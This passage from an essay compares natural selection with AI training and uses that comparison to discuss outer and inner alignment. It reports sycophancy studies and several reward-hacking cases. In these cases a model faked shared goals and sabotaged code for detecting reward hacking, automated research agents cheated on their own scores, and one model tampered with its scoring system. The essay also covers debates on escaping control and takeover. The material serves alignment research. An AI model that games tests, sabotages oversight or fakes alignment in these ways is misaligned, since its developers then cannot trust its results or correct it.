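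People rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more likely to want to use the same source again. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise. This strengthens the case that OpenAI's failure was one of outer alignment, although the experiments compared only approving and disapproving replies, with no neutral one, and all the participants lived in the United States.

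Cheng and colleagues recorded people's intentions immediately after a single exchange and did not measure wellbeing directly. On a strictly hedonist view, an hour of feeling in the right might even count in favour of the flattering chatbot. The harm would come later, if the person lost a friend because they never apologised. The results are therefore better evidence that people can approve of bad advice than that chatbots make people's lives worse overall.

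### Passing the test without doing the task

Programming tasks have a more objective reward, because a computer can run tests on the code. But tests check only some of what the developer wants. A model can learn to write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developer didn't want.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on how learning to cheat affects a language model's other behaviour. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training programme, chosen because a model could pass the tests dishonestly. The model learned to cheat, and at around the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' goals and cooperated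 with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

The cheating was an outer failure, since it earned full reward on the tests. The sabotage is harder to classify. It earned no reward during training, so learning only to pass programming tests would not explain it. It was an inner failure in the looser sense of the term, because the model had acquired a broader tendency than the reward required.

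A variation on the experiment supports this diagnosis. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated at almost every opportunity, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. The tests and rewards were the same in both cases, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that a model comes to act like a rule-breaker only when its cheating goes against instructions.

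The researchers also tried ordinary safety training with chat conversations. The model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in longer programming work, so a developer who tested it only in chats would have thought the problem was solved. The documents on cheating made this model more likely to cheat, so the experiment shows what can follow from reward hacking but is little evidence of how often reward hacking happens in normal training.

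A third case is an outer alignment failure almost by construction. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model that was trained on legal reasoning with a reward for surface features, such as citations and legal jargon. The researchers also recorded a score for true performance. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the surface reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true score stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the surface reward averaged 1.02 and the true score averaged 0.03. The model learned to produce the rewarded features, which turned out to be almost unrelated to the quality of its legal reasoning.

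### Why a partial objective can start well and end badly

In the legal case, more training brought no benefit at any stage. Theorists have paid more attention to proxies that help at first and then do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) presented the standard early model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the model, a designer values several features of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between the features. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation service care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community wellbeing, but include only the first two in the objective. As the system optimizes this objective, total value rises, levels off and then drops.

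Two features are enough to show why. Let A be users' engagement and B their wellbeing, and suppose that the designer values both equally, so that total value is A + B. Each extra unit of engagement takes more from wellbeing than the one before:

B = 10 − A²/20

| Engagement (A) | Wellbeing (B) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | −10 | 10 |
| 30 | −35 | −5 |

A system that maximises engagement makes things better until A reaches 10, so the early results would please its developer. After that point, every gain in engagement lowers the total.

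Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any fixed objective that leaves out a valued feature eventually does unlimited harm if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. The second condition would fail in the example if wellbeing could not drop below zero. The system would then have to stop at an engagement of about 14.1, and the total would also be about 14.1, which is worse than the best point but better than the start. The need to be reasonably healthy to breed similarly puts a partial lower limit on an animal's wellbeing, at least until it has finished breeding.

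The paper's main remedy is to change the objective as the world changes. A designer who checks the system at A = 10 can stop it or tell it to work on wellbeing. The proof assumes that the system never wastes resources, so it lowers wellbeing only when doing so increases engagement, and that it moves slowly enough for the designer to react. OpenAI's rollback was a crude version of this remedy, and it worked because reacting within a weekend was fast enough.

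Later work found the rise and fall in real language models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall also appears in training methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, credits Gao and colleagues with showing that the gap between the proxy and the true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but that each round helps less than the last.

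How soon the decline starts depends on where the proxy's errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this for a system with a handful of possible outputs, whose true reward starts at 0.31. When the proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at first, moderate optimisation raises the true reward to about 0.67, but stronger optimisation lowers it to 0.40. When the proxy overrates an output that is already common, even a method with tightly limited options can go wrong early. In one case the true reward was 0.04 while the proxy was 0.87.

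The error in the measure can also be small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies agents that get a little reward for reaching something useful only as a step towards a goal. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but then puts the agent out of action for so long that it can reach the goal only once every 50 steps. That averages 2 per step. If the agent also earns a proxy reward of 5 for every step it spends at the halfway point, it will stay there and never reach the goal. Inherited tastes also reward means, and in the economists' models this made animals fitter, but selection had a very long time to get the size of the reward right.

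In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when such failures become disastrous. They compare a very capable agent that pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes with a robot whose untrained controller makes it fall over. The robot is useless but harmless, because an agent needs to understand the world to do great damage to it. Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe would take either an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants or a limit on the agent's abilities. The right limit would leave the agent useful.

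Marklund and colleagues make the strong claim that their results cover any objective that current AI companies produce. But they acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Their theorem is about an objective that stays fixed, so it gives little reason to expect disaster from an update like GPT-4o's, which OpenAI withdrew within days. It gives more reason to worry about a system that could act on a bad objective faster than people could replace it.

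### How well developers can correct these failures

By 2026, researchers were using AI agents to help fix problems in other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known problems, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in small open models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw the model's scores on three to five tests. It kept trying for up to 48 hours.

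The scoring made some allowance for the tests being imperfect proxies. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how far the new method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one test scored zero overall. They also kept a further test hidden from the agents. On all ten problems, the method that scored highest on the visible tests also improved the result on the hidden one. When the agents had only one test to work on, their gains did not carry over.

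Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy. Sycophancy had the lowest result of the ten problems, and it is also the one that most resembles a conflict between approval and wellbeing. The ranking is rough, because the agents worked on different models and tests for different problems.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also worked on seven of the problems, and each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

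The repairs had side effects, as chicken breeding does. In the first version of the study, Chen and colleagues found that the ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general ability missed this because it had too few test questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also did some reward hacking themselves. Of 1,601 methods they proposed, 39 involved cheating, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result.

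Chen and colleagues then tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had been working directly to raise the audit score, so the 65% may overstate how well the approach worked.

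The study first appeared under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title adds "well-characterized", an important qualification because an agent can't work on a failure that nobody has written a test for. No test in GPT-4o's release process measured its sycophancy, for example. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated work on them could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

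Results from Anthropic's frontier models are also mixed. *Reward Hacking* is a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model. According to the notes, Mythos Preview cheated less than any other model Anthropic tested on programming problems with no honest solution, but it still cheated 37.5% of the time in one version of the test and 20% in another. In a separate assessment, it twice tampered with the scoring system so that it always received a perfect score.

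After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that models cannot solve using only permitted actions. Anthropic also said reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance. So developers now correct known failures quickly, often within days, but they still find some of the worst ones only after release.

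### What evolution could not have told us

Unlike the welfare reading, these cases do not require an imagined designer. OpenAI published what it wanted before it trained the model, so calling the result misaligned simply means that the company missed its own standard.

AI researchers can also change one thing and run the training again. MacDiarmid and colleagues kept the rewards the same and changed the instructions, which showed that the rewards did not account for all of the model's misbehaviour. Nobody can rerun the gazelle's evolution with a slightly different relationship between pain and survival. Researchers can rerun the simulations of animals with evolved rewards, but the animals' happiness is only a number that the researchers defined, whereas people can check legal reasoning and whether code works.

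Direct evidence is therefore better at showing that an objective caused a failure, but no better at showing how common such failures are. Researchers write about the sycophantic GPT-4o update because it went wrong, and they designed the programming problems with no honest solution to elicit cheating. Nobody has counted the updates in which an imperfect reward did no noticeable harm, and the GPT-4o update would have counted as one of these if judged by OpenAI's own measures.

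## How closely natural selection resembles AI training

Premise 5 of the welfare reading is that AI training resembles natural selection in the respect that matters, because both processes increase one quantity and produce other good things only to the extent that those things help increase it. Critics of evolutionary analogies have found many differences between the two processes, but most of these critics were attacking the inner reading, which treats people's indifference to genetic fitness as a warning about the goals of AI systems. Their objections are often weaker against the other two readings.

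### A process without intentions

Nobody set a target for natural selection, so it can't have missed one. Biologists have long disliked language that suggests otherwise, and the use of evolution in debates about AI has added to their irritation. PZ Myers, a biologist who writes the blog Pharyngula, complained in *Biology don't care* (2026) that AI advocates use evolutionary concepts in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". "Inclusive genetic fitness", a popular phrase in writing about AI alignment, may be an example. A commenter in one online debate pointed out that the phrase conflates inclusive fitness, a property of organisms, with frequency, a property of genes.

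All three readings can be stated literally. The welfare reading, for example, is that animals that suffered more sometimes left more descendants, and that the suffering did not reduce their fitness. This can be true without natural selection having intentions.

OpenAI had published what it wanted from GPT-4o, and its engineers could look up the reward signals they had used. Nobody intended or wrote down an objective for natural selection, so each writer has to infer one. Some count copies of human genes, some look at a gene's share of the population, and others compare how many children people have with how many they could have had. Humans do very well on the first measure but badly on the last.

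This is a difficulty for the inner and reward readings because they measure the outcome by fitness, so changing the definition can turn a failure into a success. The welfare reading measures the outcome by wellbeing, so it depends less on how fitness is defined. But it has a similar weakness, because the wishes of its benevolent designer also have to be reconstructed.

### When one party is trained and another is harmed

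The fox that natural selection shapes is also the one that goes hungry. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI trained the model but its users got the bad advice, and as far as anyone knows, the model itself was not harmed.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 shows what the two cases still have in common. Let w be the number of offspring an animal leaves, and let z be any quantity that offspring inherit in full, such as a typical level of wellbeing. In one generation, selection changes the average of z by

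change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive if animals with a high z tend to leave more offspring and negative if they tend to leave fewer. It doesn't depend on how much z matters to the animal.

The same equation describes a simple kind of AI training. Let w be the reward for a chatbot's answer and z the answer's benefit to the user, and suppose training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward. At first, half the answers are flattering, with a reward of 0.8 and a benefit of −1, and half are candid, with a reward of 0.6 and a benefit of +1. The average reward is 0.7 and the covariance is −0.1. After one round of training, 57% of the answers are flattering, and the average benefit falls from 0 to about −0.14. Real training methods use more complicated updates, but the user's benefit still affects them only through the reward.

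Almost nothing that biologists and economists have worked out about the covariance between fitness and wellbeing carries over to AI training. An animal's feelings help control its behaviour. Pain makes it rest an injured leg and hunger makes it search for food, so theorists can ask which feelings would lead to the most offspring. A user's feelings don't control a chatbot in this way, and they enter training only if the user presses a feedback button or keeps paying, or if a researcher measures them. Rayo and Becker's result that an animal should be happy about half the time therefore implies nothing about how happy a chatbot's users will be.

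When the roles separate, the argument no longer relies on premises 2 and 3, which concern how selection shapes feelings. It instead requires evidence that rewards and users' interests diverge, which has to come from work on AI, such as Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery.

An animal's wellbeing and its reproduction depend on the same body, so a miserable animal often fails to breed. This gives animals some protection that chatbot users lack, because the users' misery doesn't impair the chatbot. But users can complain, switch to a competitor or vote for regulation, and animals can do nothing comparable about their genes.

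A parasite and its host may be a closer natural parallel to AI training than a fox and its hunger. Selection acts on the parasite, but the host is harmed, and the host's health matters only as far as it affects the parasite's spread. This parallel doesn't always predict harm. For example, bees evolved to collect food for themselves, and flowers benefit. Kulveit and colleagues make the same kind of argument about culture, with people as the hosts.

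If AI systems could feel, the system being trained could also be the one harmed by a badly chosen objective. A company that trained a conscious system for speed and accuracy, without considering how the work felt, would be in much the same position as a breeder of broiler chickens. All five premises could then apply to the system itself. The other two readings concern only whether a trained agent pursues its target, so they don't depend on who is harmed.

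### Two levels of learning

Soares used "sharp left turn" for a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. The precedent usually cited is human history, in which natural selection slowly produced brains that soon far outpaced it. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this happened for a reason that has no counterpart in AI training.

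Natural selection changes genes, which set up a brain's learning rules and rewards. The brain then learns throughout the animal's life. In most species that learning is lost when the animal dies, so the next generation inherits only the genes. AI training directly adjusts the numbers that produce the system's behaviour, and developers keep the result.

Pope estimates how much learning is lost when each generation of animals dies. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of selection. Even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. On this account, human abilities grew rapidly once people could teach their children, because a vast amount of learning had been going to waste. AI developers have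 no comparable waste to eliminate, since they already put most of their computing power into one large training run.

These figures are only illustrative. One brain update and one generation of selection need not contain similar amounts of information, and nobody has measured the fraction of a generation's learning that culture preserves. The general point would hold even if both numbers were far off.

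The two levels also affect the argument from contraception. In its usual form, the argument is that evolution trained humans in one environment and they now behave differently in another. Everyone alive today grew up in the modern environment, and their brains learned from modern food, films and friends, with rewards set by genes. Pope therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs. The difference between them does not show what happens when a single trained system moves to new surroundings.

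Pope had argued earlier that selection never had a chance to make people care about genetic fitness. Selection can only favour variants that exist, and no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so no one could have valued it slightly more than their neighbours did. Pope compares AI developers who worry about evolution's record to car makers who study a rival firm run by "insane space clowns". The rival's cars explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps, so the explosions have little relevance to car makers who use ordinary hubcaps.

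People disagree about whether training is more like evolution or a lifetime of learning. Developers usually train a network by gradient descent, changing its numbers in small steps in the direction that most improves its score. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* points out that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in a trait under selection also follows the gradient of fitness. Gradient descent would then do efficiently what selection does by producing variants and losing most of them. What a finished model picks up from examples in a prompt would be closer to an animal's learning. Buckman doesn't think the analogy is perfect and expects a better one to replace it eventually.

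Both can be right, because Buckman compares the direction in which the two processes move, while Pope compares what they change. Pope's comparison probably matters more for predicting a system's goals. A gene can influence what a person wants only by building a brain that then learns, while gradient descent changes the network's own tendencies at every step.

A second level could still return in another form. dynomight worries that AI agents that talk to one another might develop something like a culture, in which the messages that spread would be those urging agents to copy themselves. Pope also thought AI systems might speed up progress by doing AI research or by seeking out their own training data, and considered the second riskier. But Pope thought developers could study both directly, without relying on human prehistory.

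Pope's objection seriously weakens the inner reading as evidence about how likely misalignment is. It doesn't weaken the reward reading, which already describes genes as setting rewards for a learning brain. Its effect on the welfare reading depends on what wellbeing is. If hedonists are right, selection acted fairly directly on wellbeing, because genes help to determine what hurts. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, much of it depends on values that people learn, which selection influences less.

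### Fitness as a moving target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI safety and psychology, doubts that selection has a single objective. The word "fitness" can cover opposite pressures at different times. Light-coloured peppered moths were common in England until soot blackened the trees and made the moths easier for birds to spot. Dark moths then spread, and the light ones returned when the air became cleaner. Some bacteria go through a longer cycle. A strain that makes both a poison and its antidote kills its rivals. Once all the survivors are immune, making the poison wastes energy, and later so does making the antidote. When the antidote has disappeared, making the poison is an advantage again.

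Sotala illustrates the point with an imaginary breeder who has 100 moths, in which 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the light version. All the light moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, which raises the light version's share to 67.5%. If each breeding moth contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, each original light copy leaves 45 copies on average and each dark copy leaves 32.5. These averages are the fitnesses of the two versions. The breeder wanted pale moths and wasn't trying to maximise fitness, which only measures how strongly the breeder favoured each version. Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting.

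If so, people still have what selection gave them, which is a set of desires, including those for food, sex, status and children, and a way of weighing these against one another. Foragers limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, partly through infanticide. A commenter objected that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a great deal of energy. But Sotala's broader claim is that people have always weighed having children against other things they wanted. An AI system trained consistently towards one goal might then stick to it more reliably than people stick to having children.

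One commenter on the essay accepts most of this biology but still defends the analogy. The breeder could have picked "light" or "dark" at random and bred moths of that colour, so the preference for a colour comes first and fitness follows. In the wild, the state of the trees comes first, and selection favours whichever colour helps moths survive. Survival and reproduction explain why the favoured colour changed, which colour alone cannot explain. Another commenter adds that animals in a variable climate have been under selection all along for a single rule, such as "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is warm".

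The replies seem right about this. They also point out that the behaviour AI training favours can change too. A program that learns Go by playing against copies of itself may benefit from a tactic only until the copies learn to counter it. Sotala answers that the program is always rewarded for winning, and that this steadily shapes it towards one goal, whereas selection left humans with many competing motives. That difference is real, but it concerns the kind of mind that results and doesn't show that selection lacked a consistent tendency.

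In the discussion that followed, Sotala accepted that a trained system may keep doing what it learned to do even when this no longer has the effects its trainers wanted. But Sotala rejected the stronger claim that evolution gives us good reason to expect an AI system's behaviour to become unrecognisable.

According to the long reply, the weaker claim is worrying enough, because general motives such as curiosity and fear of death can lead to completely new behaviour. People have always hated disease, but they could not set out to eradicate smallpox until they understood how diseases spread. Sotala replies that people in the distant past would easily have understood the eradication of a disease, and would probably have cheered. If AI systems extended their motives in that way, their developers might be quite happy with the result.

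Sotala's argument weakens the inner reading, mainly by making the human case look less extreme, but it has little effect on the welfare reading. If selection favours a changing set of traits, but never wellbeing for its own sake, animals are no better off than if selection had a single fixed target.

### Success by gene count

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argues the opposite of the inner reading. If the objective is to replicate the genes that define a species, humans are an enormous success. On a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1, Cannell puts humans above 10,000. The number of gene copies rose as human intelligence rapidly increased.

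Cannell adds that if intelligence usually led species to stop breeding, the ground might be full of ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs that had done so, but there are none. Cannell admits that this evidence is biased in one respect, because we would not be here to discuss it if our own ancestors had stopped breeding.

Critics replied that selection favours genes for increasing their share of the population, not for producing large totals, so a gene can spread even if it makes the population shrink. Suppose carriers of a gene always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but everyone has fewer offspring as the gene spreads. When the gene is rare, non-carriers leave 1.05 offspring each and the population grows. When almost everyone has it, non-carriers leave 0.85 and carriers leave 0.935, so the population halves about every ten generations.

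Cannell answers that selection between groups and between species limits the spread of such genes. His critics say that most selection happens among genes within a population, and his examples give little reason to doubt this.

A large population is also weak evidence of what any one person wants, which would matter a great deal if a single AI system became very powerful. During Cannell's online debate with one of these critics in October 2023, a reader asked him about a superintelligent AI that valued human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person values having as many descendants as possible. Cannell did not count that as a success. He compared it to one medieval person taking over the world by magic, and estimated a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still do well by the standard of fitness.

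He was more hopeful about a world with many AI systems. If each system cared slightly about people and the systems' selfish aims conflicted, their shared concern for people might prevail. Another reader thought the whole argument was circular, because humanity's score stays high only if humanity survives, and the argument is about whether it will survive AI.

dynomight tries a finer measure. Few people set out to spread their genes, but they do pursue narrower goals that helped their ancestors to reproduce. dynomight takes seven such goals from a model that Kenrick and colleagues published in 2010, and scores how strongly modern people still pursue each one. A score of 10 means as strongly as in the evolutionary past.

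| Goal | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Food, warmth and other bodily needs | 9.5 | People avoid starving and freezing, but many eat badly |
| Safety | 9 | People fear violence more than traffic |
| Friends and family | 6 | Many adults could have more friends with moderate effort |
| Status | 10 | Interest has not declined at all |
| Finding a mate | 8 | Technology offers substitutes |
| Keeping a mate | 8 | Divorce has fallen since the 1980s, but the comparison with the past is very uncertain |
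| Raising children | 7 | Birth rates are falling, but some people go to great lengths to have a child |

The average is 8.2, though dynomight admits to making the numbers up. The list includes only goals with a strong link to ancestral reproduction, because otherwise one could claim that evolution had successfully aligned people to watch short videos. But a list of basic human motives will tend to contain things that people still want, so the choice of goals probably explains part of the high average.

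dynomight draws two conflicting conclusions from the scores. Perhaps evolution failed when it broke reproduction down into these goals, because none of them leads people to donate sperm or eggs. One Dutch donor may have about 1,000 children, which no ordinary family life can match. Or perhaps evolution did rather well, since people who have birth control still have children on purpose, sometimes with the help of difficult fertility treatment. dynomight gives culture much of the credit for this, and notes that an AI system might have nothing similar to keep it on course.

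Cannell's argument is compatible with the welfare reading and may even support it. Another commenter suggested measuring a species' success by its total body weight. By that measure, only cattle outrank humans, and they do so because people breed them for food. Their success is not evidence that they have good lives. And if humans fully satisfy natural selection's objective, any remaining gap between their fitness and their wellbeing is due to outer misalignment alone.

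### Developers can inspect and revise

Selection can't favour a gene now because it will be useful in a thousand years, and it can't examine a brain to find out why an animal behaves well. Developers can plan ahead, study a model's internal workings and test it in situations they have invented. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, uses these differences against the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. (Carlsmith was about to take a job at Anthropic, and says the essay represents only his own views.)

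Carlsmith summarises the book's argument in three steps. First, training will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward. Second, the world such a system would most like to create would be worthless by human standards. Third, a superintelligent system could take over and create that world. Carlsmith finds the first step plausible, though he is less sure of it than Yudkowsky and Soares are, and he denies that the conclusion follows.

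Part of his case is that humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, as Pope also argued, whereas language models learn early on what people mean by honesty or helpfulness. Training can reinforce honesty once a system knows what it is, although that knowledge alone doesn't make the system honest.

Unlike natural selection, AI developers can test what a system values. Carlsmith thinks that a competent investigator could easily have discovered that ancestral humans did not value reproduction for its own sake. The investigator could have offered foragers a choice between delicious food and a bland diet that would give them more grandchildren. Developers can also make a system more capable while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then test and retrain it at that level before giving it more freedom. By contrast, contraception arrived along with many other new technologies,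 and nobody had checked beforehand how people would use it.

Joe Carlsmith's main argument is that an AI system's motives don't have to be exactly right. Suppose training gives a system a concept he calls "schmonesty", which matches honesty in every test but differs in some odd cases. The difference could be disastrous if the system were redesigning the whole world to be as schmonest as possible, but schmonesty may work well enough if the system only has to reject dishonest ways of doing its job. Similarly, image classifiers make some mistakes that no human would, but they still recognise most new pictures of cats. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith said he knew of no good argument that slightly wrong motives would usually make a system unwilling to accept correction.

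Yudkowsky and Soares don't appear to have replied to the essay directly, but they had already addressed parts of it. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare gradient descent with natural selection because both blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour is right. They also argue, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that today's systems only occasionally encounter situations radically unlike their training, whereas a superintelligence would encounter them constantly. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but avoidable if developers keep training and testing systems on the tasks those systems actually do.

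A commenter who defended Yudkowsky and Soares argued that good behaviour so far is weak evidence, because a system that cared only about reward would also behave well until it was clever enough to escape control. Carlsmith complains that some pessimists treat incidents such as Sydney as bad news but don't treat the rarity of such incidents as good news. Both points are fair. Passing a test is uninformative if an unsafe system would pass it too, but current systems have sometimes failed, so not all the tests are of that kind. Carlsmith still calls the prospect of relying on superintelligent systems with alien drives extremely scary.

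This debate is almost entirely about the inner reading. Carlsmith divides making AI safe into steps. The first is to get a system to follow instructions in safe settings, using accurate evaluations of whether it does, and he assumes that developers have done this. The welfare reading is about cases in which they haven't, as with OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-4o.

The ability to revise weakens the welfare reading because a developer can judge a model by something other than its training objective, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. Natural selection also eliminates failures, but success in every generation depends on reproduction, and the process has no step that corresponds to noticing that an old elephant is starving.

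People may notice a problem and still not fix it, particularly when a fix is expensive and their competitors don't bother. Lameness in chickens, for example, persisted even though it was always easy to see.
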